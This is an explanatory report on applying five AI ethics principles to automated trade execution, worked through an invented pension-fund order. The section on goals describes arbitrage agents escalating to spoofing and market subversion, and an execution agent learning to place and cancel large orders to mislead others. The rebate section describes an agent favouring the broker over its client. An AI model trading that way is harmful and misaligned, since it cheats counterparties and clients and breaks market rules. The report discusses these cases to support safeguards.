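# Applying the five principles of trustworthy AI to automated financial trading

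## The five principles and the traders they apply to

In automated trading, software buys and sells securities without a person entering each order. Banks, brokers, funds and specialised trading firms all use it. Some of their newer programs learn how to trade from data, while older ones follow rules that a programmer wrote. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's market regulators, found in a consultation that firms increasingly use AI to support trading decisions, as A&O Shearman's *IOSCO publishes consultation report on AI in capital markets* (2025) summarises.

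Over the past decade ethicists, companies and governments have also drawn up principles that any AI system should satisfy. One influential list has five: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability. None of these is specific to financial trading, so applying them to a trading program means working out what each requires of software that may send thousands of orders a day, and how to tell whether the software complies.

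### Where the principles come from

*AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) reports the work of a European committee led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. The committee wanted to stop lists of AI principles from multiplying, so it produced the five principles by merging six existing documents: the Asilomar AI Principles, the Montreal Declaration, the general principles of the engineers' association IEEE, a statement by the European Commission's ethics advisers, a five-point code from a House of Lords committee, and the tenets of the Partnership on AI, whose members include technology companies, academics and civil society groups.

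*A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) draws on six documents. Each had to be recent, come from a reputable body of at least national scope, and concern AI's effect on society as a whole. The last rule excluded documents specific to one industry, so the generality that critics complain of was deliberate. The six documents yielded 47 principles, after Floridi and Cowls set aside five of the 23 Asilomar principles, which concerned research practice, and five of the Partnership on AI's eight tenets.

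Floridi and Cowls then compared the 47 principles with the four headings that medical ethicists commonly use: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. These headings covered a great deal, but not everything. All six documents also called, in varying words, for people to be able to understand what an AI system does and to hold someone accountable for it. In medicine it is usually clear who is the doctor and who is the patient, but with AI a small group builds systems that change the lives of nearly everyone else, and the same person may be in either role. So they added a fifth heading, explicability.

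Beneficence requires AI to promote the well-being of people and, on wider readings, of the planet. Non-maleficence requires it to avoid causing harm, whether by accident or through deliberate misuse. This is a separate requirement because a system can benefit one person while harming another. Autonomy here means human autonomy, so people should choose which decisions to hand to a machine and keep the power to take them back. Floridi and Cowls call this meta-autonomy. Justice, in the ethical rather than the legal sense, covers correcting past unfairness, sharing the benefits of AI and preventing new inequities. Explicability combines intelligibility, which means being able to understand how a system works, with accountability, which means establishing who is responsible for the way it works.

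The extent of agreement on the five principles is open to doubt. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed a wider body of guidelines from companies, research institutions and public bodies and also found convergence on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility, and privacy. Beneficence and autonomy are not among them, although Vayena also co-authored *AI4People*. Jobin and colleagues also found that the guidelines differed substantially on what the shared principles meant and whom they applied to.

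### From principles to conditions of trust

Thiebes, Lins and Sunyaev (2020), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, adopt Floridi's five principles as conditions and require a system to fulfil all of them. Their paper concerns electronic markets, and its opening examples of AI going wrong include deepfakes, racial bias and autonomous trading agents that quickly run up uncontrolled losses. They cite the millions of dollars that firms lost through erroneous algorithms in high-frequency trading. On their definition, users perceive AI as trustworthy when people develop, deploy and use it in ways that ensure it complies with all relevant laws, is robust and, especially, adheres to general ethical principles.

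In the research that Thiebes and colleagues build on, trust means a willingness to depend on another party that one does not fully control. A pension fund that hands an order to a broker depends in this way on both the broker and the broker's software. Thiebes and colleagues distinguish between the two, since one can judge a firm by its motives and honesty but a program only by characteristics such as what it can do and how reliably it does it.

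The definition concerns AI that users *perceive* as trustworthy, but a fund can trust a trader that does not deserve it, for instance after a run of calm days. Anyone who has to approve a trader needs a stricter reading, in which the five principles are conditions for deserving trust and somebody has to produce evidence that the trader meets them.

The European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG), of which Floridi was a member, did much to popularise the phrase "trustworthy AI". Its *Draft Ethics Guidelines* of December 2018 adopted all five principles from Floridi's own committee, with beneficence explained as "Do Good". The final text, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (April 2019), has four principles, which Mittelstadt (2019) lists in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* as respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and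 explicability. The final text partly retains beneficence by including "societal and environmental well-being" among its seven requirements, alongside human oversight, robustness, privacy, transparency, non-discrimination and accountability, so Floridi and Cowls mark the guidelines as containing all five principles.

The difference has practical consequences for trading. A program that harms nobody but buys shares no more cheaply than a clerk placing orders by telephone could satisfy the four principles. It would be hard to justify under the fifth, because its owner could not point to any good it does.

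### Order books and large orders

Shares trade on an exchange through an order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell at each price. If the highest offer to buy a share is €49.99 and the lowest offer to sell is €50.01, the two-cent gap between them is the spread. A trader in a hurry sends a market order, which trades immediately at the best available price. If the trader can wait, they send a limit order, which sets the worst price they will accept and stays in the book until someone trades against it or the trader cancels it. Market makers are firms that keep offers standing on both sides. They earn the spread but risk the price moving against what they hold.

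If the order book holds 2,000 shares for sale at €50.01 and 3,000 at €50.02, a market order for half a million would use up both offers and keep buying at higher prices, and everyone watching would learn that a big buyer had arrived. Brokers therefore split a large "parent" order into small "child" orders and spread them over time. An execution agent is an automated trader that does this work, carrying out a purchase or sale that someone else has decided on.

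*Trading Algorithms* (Beason and Wahal, 2020) examines one large provider of execution algorithms, with 961 clients between 2012 and 2016. Its 2.3 million parent orders generated 300 million child submissions, about 130 for each parent. Nobody reads each submission before it goes out, so people have to settle most of what the principles require of an execution agent before trading starts.

### Fixed rules, learned policies and language models

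The simplest execution agents follow fixed rules. One common rule is to buy equal amounts throughout the day, so an order for 500,000 shares over eight and a half hours becomes about 980 shares a minute. Anyone who reads the rule knows what the program will do, including when it will trade badly.

An autonomous trader chooses its own way to reach a goal. One way to build one is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to repeat actions that earned it reward. In *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models*, Espana, Hafsi and colleagues (2025) trained an agent this way to fill a large order in steps. Its goal was to limit both its effect on the price and its implementation shortfall, which is the cost of a trade measured against the price at the time of the decision to trade. The agent is a Double Deep Q-Network, in which one neural network learns to estimate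 how much reward each available action will eventually bring and a second keeps those estimates from running too high. It practised in a simulated order book, where its purchases temporarily moved the price and other orders reacted. It outperformed standard approaches across several training configurations.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders*, Cheridito and Weiss (2025) let their agent choose between trading immediately with market orders and waiting in the order book with limit orders. The agent also beat the usual benchmarks in simulated markets where the other participants included traders sending random orders, traders responding to imbalances in the book, and a strategic trader building or selling a position of its own. Both results show that a program can find a good way to execute an order without being given one, but they don't show how it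 would behave among real firms that study it and adapt, because the researchers decide how everyone else in a simulation trades.

Language-model agents are the newest type. Software passes prices, news and account details to a model as text, and the model replies with an action such as buying or selling. These agents are slow by market standards. In *LiveMACE* (2026), a benchmark that uses live prices and pretend money, they decide every four hours. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that traded real money in 3,505 accounts over 21 days, deciding about every five minutes, and 16.2% of the accounts finished in profit. The agents traded twelve joke cryptocurrencies with a 2.3% fee on each swap, so the figure is weak evidence of how such agents would do with shares.

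Barton and colleagues' more useful finding for someone specifying a trader is that the system around the model affected behaviour more than the strategy text users wrote. In a second fleet, mostly practice accounts, the display listed only the top three symbols in each category. Agents picked the third-ranked gainer about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which they could not see. Their typical position stayed at five times the money staked on it, with the rest borrowed, whether the market was calm or volatile. The developers tried making the model calculate, before each trade, how far the price could move before the venue forcibly closed the position. Agents that did the calculation traded just as large and suffered forced closure more often than those that did not (5.8% against 1.2%). Barton and colleagues concluded that the remedy has to be applied where orders leave the system, since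 urging the model in the prompt had failed.

*AlphaForgeBench* (2026) reports that language models can produce drastically different trades on repeated runs of the same task, even with settings that should make their output repeatable. One good test run is therefore little evidence that an agent will perform well again.

The boundaries between the types are not sharp. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) describes three generations of automation, first of rules, then of predictions and now of whole workflows, and notes that institutions often combine all three. A reinforcement-learning execution agent does not fit neatly into one generation, since it learns like the second but acts like the third. Gong also holds that most real agents work under "bounded autonomy", acting within preset limits while people handle exceptions. That seems plausible for regulated firms, although the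 paper is conceptual and does not count cases. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026), a survey, includes continuous learning among the defining features of agents. A trader that keeps learning after its approval will, after some weeks, differ somewhat from the version that was approved.

### One order, and the people it touches

One invented case illustrates all five principles. A pension fund has decided to buy 500,000 shares of a company within one trading day, at about €50 each, or about €25 million in all. Its broker gives the order to an execution agent trained by reinforcement learning. The agent chooses the timing, size and price of each child order, but not the company or the total number of shares.

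On an order of this size, one basis point (a hundredth of one per cent) is worth €2,500. If the price was €50.00 when the fund decided to buy and the agent pays €50.05 on average, the shortfall is ten basis points, or €25,000 of the members' money.

The fund is not the only party with something at stake:

- The client is the fund and, behind it, the people whose pensions it pays. They gain if the agent buys cheaply and lose if it buys badly or gives its intentions away.
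- The broker earns a commission and keeps a customer. It also answers to its regulator if the agent misbehaves.
- Counterparties sell the agent its shares. Some are market makers, others may be pension funds themselves. A sale at an honest price can suit both sides, while a sale at a price that the agent has distorted cheats one of them.
- Everyone else in the market relies on the price being informative and on finding someone to trade with. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded in the SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) that algorithmic trading had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but that some types may make periods of stress worse.
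- The public, including people who own no shares, bears part of the cost if disorder in a market spreads to the rest of the economy.

These interests conflict even when everybody behaves well. When the pension fund pays a cent less, the seller receives a cent less, and a principle of beneficence cannot remove that conflict.

### From principle to evidence

Getting from a principle to a decision about this trader takes four steps. Someone states the principle, derives a requirement that the trader can meet or fail, builds a control that enforces the requirement, and collects evidence that the control works.

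Under non-maleficence, for example, AI HLEG's draft counts financial harm among the harms to avoid, and the agent could cause it by moving the price sharply with an oversized order. The requirement might be that no single child order exceeds 5,000 shares. The control would be a check outside the agent that rejects anything larger. As evidence, the broker would keep the record of a test in which engineers sent the check a series of oversized orders and it rejected every one. The broker would also keep the reasoning behind the 5,000-share limit, because even a check that works perfectly won't prevent the harm if the limit is wrong.

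The procedure has precedents. AI HLEG drew on the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's scheme for turning values into design requirements by first specifying a value and then making it operational. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes internal audits that compare a system with its organisation's declared principles before release. The risk analysis starts from the ways the system could fail to meet those principles.

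### Are the principles too general to use?

Thiebes and colleagues, who promote the five principles, concede that the principles are "highly general", that they can conflict, and that existing frameworks give little or no guidance on putting them into practice. *From What to How* (2019), co-written by Floridi, who also promotes the principles, describes the gap between principles and practice as large.

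Mittelstadt pressed this objection furthest. He argued that borrowing from medical ethics is misleading because medicine has four things that AI development lacks: common aims and duties to the patient, a professional history with settled norms, proven methods for translating principles into practice, and strong mechanisms of legal and professional accountability. Reasonable people also sincerely disagree about what words like "fairness" mean, and the different meanings lead to different requirements. Agreement on the word can hide this disagreement until somebody has to build something. Mittelstadt concluded that wide support for a principle does not carry over to the rules that people derive from it, so each step from principle to norm and from norm to technical requirement needs its own justification.

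Trading compares somewhat better with medicine than AI in general does. A broker has a client, and European law requires it to seek the best possible result for that client. Exchanges and regulators have long experience of manipulation, and they can fine a firm or withdraw its licence. But the broker has no such duty to the seller on the other side of the trade or to the public, so the likeness to medicine extends only to the client. Methods for putting the principles into practice are also uneven. Capping the size of an order is routine engineering, but there is no comparable routine for making an execution agent just.

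Regulators have begun to supply some of the middle layer. In May 2026 IOSCO issued a supervisory toolkit that covers the whole life of an AI system and extends to agentic AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026). The toolkit is deliberately non-binding and non-prescriptive, so firms and their supervisors still largely choose the limits.

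General principles leave contested words undefined, so a translation for trading can meet Mittelstadt's objection only by stating which meaning it adopts and for whose benefit. In the pension fund's case, fairness could mean that the broker's agent serves small clients as well as it serves large ones, or that it does not exploit slower traders on the other side of the book. An agent could meet the first standard and fail the second. The translation must then give a measurable quantity, a limit with a reason for it, and a test that the trader could fail. It should also record who made each choice, so that anyone who disagrees with the result can find the step where they disagree.

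## Stating whom the trader should benefit and measuring it

AI HLEG's draft explained beneficence as "Do Good", which is too vague for an engineer to implement or an approver to check. A usable version names the people the trader should benefit, with a measure and a baseline for each. For the pension fund's order, the broker might write: "Buy 500,000 shares by the close, at a lower total cost to the fund than our fixed-schedule algorithm would have achieved, and without making the shares harder for others to trade."

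The fund is the main beneficiary, and the broker can measure its gain in euros. The broker also gains, through its commission and perhaps through payments from exchanges, and the document should list that income next to the fund's saving. For other traders, the purpose is only that conditions get no worse. The broker can check this by comparing the spread and the number of shares on offer near the best price while the agent is buying with those at similar times when it isn't. The sellers are not beneficiaries, since the agent's job is to pay them as little as it honestly can. The document should say so rather than promise a benefit to everybody, which no agent could deliver.

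### What one order costs

The usual measure of the fund's gain is implementation shortfall. André Perold (1988), in *The Implementation Shortfall*, compared a real portfolio with an imaginary one that trades instantly and without cost at the price when the manager decides. For a purchase, the difference is:

shortfall = shares bought × (average price paid − decision price) + shares not bought × (final price − decision price) + fees

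Suppose the share price was €50.00 when the fund decided to buy, and the agent bought all 500,000 shares at an average of €50.06, with fees of €0.01 a share. The price difference cost €30,000 and the fees €5,000, so the shortfall is €35,000, or 14 basis points of the €25 million order. If the fixed-schedule algorithm would have cost 18 basis points, or €45,000, the agent saved the fund €10,000.

The middle term matters when an agent fails to finish the order. Suppose it had held out for low prices and bought only 400,000 shares, at an average of €50.04, on a day when the price closed at €50.40. Its average price looks better than before, but each of the 100,000 missing shares now costs 40 cents more. The full shortfall is €60,000, or 24 basis points.

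The choice of starting price is also debatable. *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* (2026) measures shortfall from the mid-price (halfway between the best offers to buy and sell) when the order starts, not when the manager decides to trade. This is fair to the broker, which isn't responsible if the fund waited an hour to send the order. But if the price rose three cents in that hour, the measure leaves out €15,000 of the fund's cost, so the fund should ask for the shortfall from both starting prices. The paper also uses a second benchmark, the average price of all trades in the market weighted by their size. An agent that pushes the price up also raises this average, because its own purchases are included in it, and on a large order this can hide much of the extra cost.

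### Proving the saving

A saving of €10,000 on one order proves very little, because the share price moves all day for reasons unrelated to the agent. Suppose the shortfall varies from order to order with a standard deviation of 60 basis points, and the broker wants to detect a true difference of 4 points between the agent and the fixed schedule. The number of orders it needs for each is:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 60² ÷ 4² ≈ 3,500

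The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference if it is real. To detect a 2-point difference, the broker would need four times as many orders.

Noise of 60 basis points per order is realistic. *Optimizing Broker Performance Evaluation through Intraday Modeling of Execution Cost* (Eisler and Muhle-Karbe, 2024) modelled large orders in S&P 500 futures, and its figures imply noise of about 58 basis points per order. After 1,000 such orders, the t-statistic for the cost of crossing the spread was only 0.54, while a convincing result needs about 2.

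They also suggest that the client reduce the noise by comparing the agent's prices with the average mid-price during the order, instead of the price at its start. This cancels out most of the day's market movement. In their model the noise falls to about 9 points, so by the formula above the client needs only about 80 orders on each side. However, the comparison also removes much of the agent's own effect on the price. It is therefore a poor test of how far the agent moves the market, which Eisler and Muhle-Karbe estimate separately, though it still works well for measuring how cheaply the agent crosses the spread.

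The comparison also needs random assignment, since otherwise staff may give the easy orders to the algorithm and keep the difficult ones. *Time series experiments and causal estimands* (2017) describes how AHL Partners, a firm trading mainly in futures, randomly sent orders within a set range of sizes to either human traders or algorithms.

Few clients could run such a test alone. The average client in Beason and Wahal's data sent about 2,400 parent orders between 2012 and 2016, a third of the 7,000 needed across the two sides of the test. A large broker can reach that number much sooner by pooling its clients' orders, but it should spread the test over many days because orders on the same day are affected by the same market moves. Until the test is complete, an approver should record the saving as unproven.

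### Evidence that automated trading lowers costs

The best-known evidence on spreads comes from 2003, when the New York Stock Exchange began to publish its best quotes automatically. It added stocks in stages over several months, so algorithmic trading became easier in some stocks before others. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) used this staggered start to test whether algorithmic trading caused spreads to change, and found that it narrowed them in large companies' shares. For a while the firms supplying the quotes also earned more per trade, so investors did not get the whole benefit at first.

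That result is about the algorithms of 2003. For today's learning systems, *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, asserts that AI can help narrow spreads, particularly in less liquid assets, but offers no measurement.

Evidence on learned execution mostly comes from simulations or replays of recorded data. In *RL-Exec* (2025), a reinforcement-learning agent sold Bitcoin on recorded data from February 2020. It beat selling at an even pace by 2.25 basis points over half an hour, worth $200 to $300 on a sale of $1 million, and by 23 basis points over two hours. The longer window gives the agent more freedom to choose when to sell, and one month of Bitcoin prices is weak evidence that its timing would work again. Recorded prices also don't change in response to the agent's sales, except through whatever price impact the researchers add.

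### Language models against the market

A language-model agent usually chooses what to buy as well as when, so its baseline is the index fund the client could have bought instead.

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) and *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gave models simulated money to trade at live prices. The research firm Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in its Alpha Arena contest, which Jiemian covered in *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* reports on live currency trading. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) instead replayed the 2026 market to agents day by day.

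| Test | Period | Design | Returns | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 18 Aug to 24 Oct 2025 | 21 models, US stocks | +1.8% to +6.3% | S&P 500 about +5% |
| Alpha Arena | 17 days from 18 Oct 2025 | 6 models, cryptocurrency contracts | Qwen +22.3%; four of six lost money | No index |
| Jiang and colleagues | 19 Nov 2025 to 9 Jan 2026 | Several models, US stocks and funds | GPT-5 −1.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 +0.7%, DeepSeek-V3 +14.2% | S&P 500 fund about +4.3% |
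| HKU Business School | Six weeks from April 2026 | 10 models, mainly currencies | +9.9% to −15.1% | No index |
| Wang | 2 Jan to 11 Nov 2026, replayed | 6 models, 56 US stocks | Model averages −0.6% to +8.1% | S&P 500 fund +12.1% |

The winners change from one test to the next. A DeepSeek model came first in Jiang and colleagues' test, and a later DeepSeek model came last in Hong Kong. GPT-5 was among the better stock pickers in Yu and colleagues' test but lost 59% in Alpha Arena, going by the final balance in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* (Jiemian put the loss above 62%). The markets and model versions differed, but luck would also produce this pattern. In the prediction-market test that Yu and colleagues ran alongside their stock test, 17 of the 21 models lost money.

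Wang's replay is more informative because it can run many times. Agents saw each headline only after the minute it was published, and their orders filled at the next day's opening price, with costs. Wang also replayed the crash of 2020 and the falling market of 2022, for 91 runs in all, and subtracted what each portfolio would have earned just from its exposure to the market and to styles such as growth stocks. The remainder, called alpha, is the part of a return that might reflect skill. No run had a statistically significant alpha, and the average was −2.3% a year. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, so a contest that runs each model once can't rank them reliably.

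A year of returns leaves alpha uncertain by about seven points either way, so a single run would not reveal a modest skill. The average over all the runs is stronger evidence. However, the six models were small or mid-sized, and the strongest models of late 2026 might do better.

Some findings point the other way. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reports that agents trading live often beat simply holding the asset, although no agent or model did best on every asset. Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Trading Loop*, report a practice account that gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, against 14.4% for an S&P 500 fund. But that account ran on fixed fallback rules, so its return isn't evidence of how well language models trade. In Barton and colleagues' second fleet, agents closed 41% of their trades at a profit over four days in August 2026, against 50% for a comparison group of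 ordinary traders.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, reviewed the public research up to the end of August 2026. They found no general AI method shown to earn lasting alpha after costs, across different market conditions and at a stated scale. They leave open the possibility that private systems earn such alpha, and firms with a profitable method have good reason to keep it secret.

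Even an agent that doesn't beat the market can benefit its owner by keeping to the owner's chosen level of risk, which a broker can specify and measure. When Wang added one rule to a model's prompt, asking for 30% cash in uncertain or risky markets, the agent cut its share in stocks in all six paired runs, by an average of 30 percentage points.

### Why backtests flatter

A backtest runs a strategy on past data, and most claims of profit start with a backtest. The main danger is overfitting, which means tuning a strategy until it matches chance patterns in the past data that won't recur.

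Suppose a developer tests 100 worthless strategies on one year of prices and judges them by the Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above that of safe cash by its volatility. A worthless strategy has a true ratio of zero, but its one-year result will vary around zero with a standard deviation of about one. If the strategies are independent, the best of the 100 will therefore show a ratio of about 2.5, which looks excellent. A developer who reports only that strategy can mislead readers without saying anything false. The same problem arises when engineers try many reward formulas and network sizes for an execution agent on one simulated order book and keep the version that happens to perform best on it.

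Data from the future can also leak into the test. Wang tested a simple rule that buys after good earnings headlines and sells after bad ones. It earned 32 basis points per trade when the backtest matched headlines to prices by date, because the rule could trade at the four o'clock close on news from that evening. With the correct publication times, it lost 6.7 basis points per trade. A language model's training data may also include what happened during the test period. When Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna no data and asked how individual stocks had moved in 2022, its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25.

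An approver should ask how many versions the developers tried, and should set aside some data that nobody uses until the final test. Zhu and Cai distinguish a historical test labelled "out of sample" from one that the developers committed to in advance. The second is much harder to game because the developers can't switch to a better strategy afterwards.

### Does a profitable trader benefit anyone else?

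*Ethics for Automated Financial Markets* (Cooper, Davis and colleagues, 2020) proposes market effectiveness as the ethical goal of automated trading, and argues that trading systems will largely promote it if regulation is not excessive. The case for this rests on price discovery and liquidity. Trading on new information moves prices closer to what companies are worth, which helps investors put money where it is useful. Traders who keep offers in the order book let a pension fund buy or sell when it needs to.

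Jack Hirshleifer gave the classic reason for doubt in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971). Someone who learns a fact shortly before everyone else can profit from it even if the early knowledge changes nothing that society produces. If a program works out a company's earnings one minute before the announcement, the price is right a minute sooner, but nobody builds a better factory as a result. The profit comes from whoever traded with the program during that minute. Latency arbitrage is a purer case, because all it does is trade on slower traders' outdated offers.

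The two sides describe different activities, so profit alone can't measure beneficence. A market maker that narrows the spread saves money for everyone who trades, and the evidence from New York supports the liquidity argument for that kind of firm. A program that only reacts first mostly moves money to its owner. AFM adds that when a few firms dominate trading, they can adapt to particular counterparties, which makes orders less informative and distorts price discovery.

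The pension fund's saving is also largely a transfer from the sellers, of about two cents a share. Other traders may gain a little if the agent disturbs the price less, because a jump caused only by a big buyer's hurry misleads everyone watching the price. The broker can claim this wider benefit only if it has measured the effect.

### When the firm's reward differs from the client's

Some exchanges pay brokers a small rebate when someone trades against their limit orders waiting in the book. Suppose the rebate is a tenth of a cent per share, or €500 on the whole order, and waiting for it worsens the fund's average price by one basis point, or €2,500. An agent trained to maximise the broker's profit would learn to wait, even though the fund loses more than the broker gains.

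Such conflicts show up in real orders. *Institutional Order Handling and Broker-Affiliated Trading Venues* (Anand, Samadi and colleagues, 2021) found that brokers who sent more of their institutional clients' orders to venues they owned completed less of each order and had higher implementation shortfall.

European law addresses this through the duty of best execution. The MiFID II directive requires a broker to take "all sufficient steps" to get the best possible result for its client, taking into account price, costs, speed and the likelihood of completing the trade. The broker may not accept payment for sending orders to a particular venue if that would breach the rules on conflicts of interest. The duty concerns the broker's arrangements and how well they work over time, so one expensive order does not breach it. This makes the duty hard to enforce against a slightly biased agent, for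 the same statistical reason that a small saving is hard to prove.

In the United States, brokers owe a similar duty of "reasonable diligence" under the rules of their self-regulatory body, FINRA. In July 2023 the SEC proposed a stricter rule on predictive data analytics. Firms would have had to identify where their use of such technology put their own interests ahead of investors', and then eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect rather than just disclose it. The SEC withdrew this proposal and a separate one on best execution in June 2025. For brokers, the analytics proposal covered only dealings with retail customers, so it would not have protected the pension fund even if adopted.

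The fund can get much of this protection by contract. It can require the broker to train the agent on the fund's own shortfall after all fees, to pass on any rebates, and to show the reward formula to whoever approves the agent. The contract also needs to limit how the agent lowers costs, since an agent rewarded only for low costs may learn to manipulate the price.

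## Deciding which decisions to delegate

A pension fund that wants an agent to buy shares cheaply must also decide what the agent may do to get a low price. This decision falls under the principle of human autonomy, which Floridi and Cowls found stated explicitly in four of their six source documents. The Asilomar Principles say that people should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI. The House of Lords committee asked only that nobody give AI an autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people.

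### Handing a decision over and taking it back

Floridi and Cowls also call meta-autonomy the "decide-to-delegate" model. Under this model, people need an overriding reason to give up a decision, such as a machine doing the job better. Floridi and Cowls's example of taking a decision back is a pilot who switches off the autopilot.

The reason for delegating a decision has to fit that decision. A program can compare offers on several exchanges and react within a thousandth of a second, so there is a good case for letting it choose the exchange. The case for letting it choose how many shares the fund needs is weaker, because the fund knows its own liabilities and has plenty of time to think. The case for using a learning agent instead of a fixed schedule is also weak until the broker has proved that the agent saves money, which takes thousands of orders, so the fund should delegate less until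 then.

Taking a decision back from the agent stops only its later actions. If the agent has bought 300,000 shares when the fund takes the order back at two o'clock, the fund still owns those shares and somebody has to buy the other 200,000. The broker therefore needs a fallback, such as its fixed-schedule algorithm and a human trader who can still work a large order. Sisodia (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*, warns that people who have never practised a task may be least able to take it over when the system fails. The evidence comes from school mathematics, where unrestricted use of a chatbot improved practice scores but could weaken later work without it. The same problem is plausible on trading desks, but no study in Sisodia's review has measured it there.

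Floridi and Cowls also require an informed choice, so whoever decides to delegate should know how the AI would act in their place. This becomes harder when several parties stand between the owner of the money and the software. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes chains in which a firm relies on an agent, the agent relies on a model supplier and a data provider, and each of these depends on further software. In the fund's case, the chain runs from the fund to the broker to the agent. The broker can pass on only the powers the fund gave it, so an instruction to buy one company's shares limits everyone further down the chain.

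### Why a goal is not enough

Arbitrage, which means profiting from different prices for the same asset, shows how much a bare goal hands over. In an example from the Future of Life Institute, a stock trades at $30 in one market and $32 in another, and an agent can buy in the cheap market while selling in the dear one. Wellman (2016), in *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets*, ranks four things an arbitrage agent might do, from the mildest to the most aggressive:

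1. It searches passively for price differences and trades on them.
2. It amplifies the differences by setting off price movements, for example through spoofing, which means placing orders one means to cancel so that others misread supply or demand.
3. It creates new differences, by devising new financial instruments or deliberately fragmenting a market.
4. It maliciously subverts markets.

All four levels satisfy the instruction "make money from price differences", although the person who gave it probably had only passive search in mind. The more aggressive levels require a more capable program, so an instruction that was harmless when the program could only search may become dangerous when the owner installs a better program.

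Wellman's ladder describes possibilities, and execution agents have their own version of its second level. The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a standards body that market participants run, gives an example in *AI in Trading* (2026). An agent trained to maximise execution quality might discover that it fills its orders more easily if it places large orders on the opposite side of the book and quickly cancels them. FMSB considers this conceivable but reports no actual case. The goal "buy 500,000 shares as cheaply as possible" would allow this tactic because it doesn't limit the agent to waiting for good offers, so the broker has to write down which methods the agent may use.

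### Scoring the decisions

Under Gong's principle of bounded autonomy, proposed in 2026, whether to delegate a decision to a machine depends on how much is at stake, whether anyone can reverse the decision, and its legal consequences. People should approve high-impact actions.

Sisodia's Decision Delegation Matrix classifies decisions on two scales, one combining stakes and reversibility and the other measuring the strength of independent verification. When stakes are high and verification is weak, people decide and AI only gathers and prepares material. When stakes are high and verification is strong, AI may recommend or prepare an action, but a person must approve it. When stakes are low and verification is weak, people check AI's output before using it. AI may decide only when stakes are low, the decision is reversible and verification is strong, and it must then act within limits and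 with a way to undo the decision.

The matrix considers how easily a decision can be checked, which Gong's principle leaves out. This matters because even a reversible mistake does damage until someone notices it. The broker also needs to consider legal effect, which Gong's principle covers separately but the matrix does not, because an agent could break the law with a small, cheap and easily checked order.

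A single scale for stakes and reversibility suits trading badly. A purchase of 5,000 shares is small but final, since exchanges cancel completed trades only in exceptional cases, so it fits neither row of the matrix. The broker can score the two separately and measure reversibility as the cost of restoring its original position. Reselling 5,000 shares across a two-cent spread costs about €100 plus fees. Reselling all 500,000 would cost €10,000 for the spread alone, and a sale that large would also push the price down.

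Sisodia argues that the matrix explains why banks can automate document summaries earlier than trading. But in trade execution, brokers were using software to split large orders long before a program could write a usable summary of a research report. The matrix still fits this history if one treats trading as many separate decisions. Putting €25 million into a company is a large decision, while choosing an exchange for the next 800 shares is a tiny one.

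"Verification" also covers two different tasks. Software can instantly check whether an order exceeds 5,000 shares, but nobody can instantly judge whether it was wise to send the order now instead of ten minutes later, and even afterwards the day's price noise obscures the answer. If verification means checking quality, a strict reading of the matrix would have people check every child order before it goes out, which would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Delegating the timing is still defensible because the broker can cap the cost of bad timing.

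Neither proposal has been tested as a guide to safe delegation. Gong derived the principle from a conceptual model, and Sisodia lists as an open question whether such scores predict safe deployment. The broker can still use them as a checklist. It lists every decision the trader could make, including those hidden in software settings, such as whether the agent learns from today's trades. For each one, it asks what a mistake could cost, what reversing the decision would cost, whether anyone can check it before it takes effect, and what it changes legally.

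| Decision | Possible cost of a mistake | Undoing it | Check beforehand | Legal effect | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which company, and how many shares | €25 million in the wrong company | Costs tens of thousands of euros | Needs human judgement | Creates the order | The fund |
| Venue, timing and size of an order up to 5,000 shares | €500 if the agent overpays by ten cents | About €100 plus fees | Automatic for the limits | Carries out an order already given | The agent |
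| Buying more than 10% of market volume | €15,000 if this adds five cents to the last 300,000 shares | Impossible once others have noticed the buyer | Automatic for the volume, human for the reason | Broker must avoid disorderly trading | The agent, with approval |
| Paying above €50.50 | €5,000 for each extra cent on the full order | Means selling at a loss if the price falls back | Automatic for the price, human for the reason | May exceed what the fund agreed to pay | The agent, with approval |
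| Trading another security | No natural ceiling | Depends on the security | Automatic | Outside the fund's instruction | People alone |
| Altering the agent's limits | Exposes the fund to every mistake the limits prevent | Trades made meanwhile stand | Needs a review | Changes what the fund and broker agreed | People alone |
| Retraining | Unknown new behaviour | Restoring the old version leaves its trades standing | Needs days of testing | Approval covered the old version | People alone |

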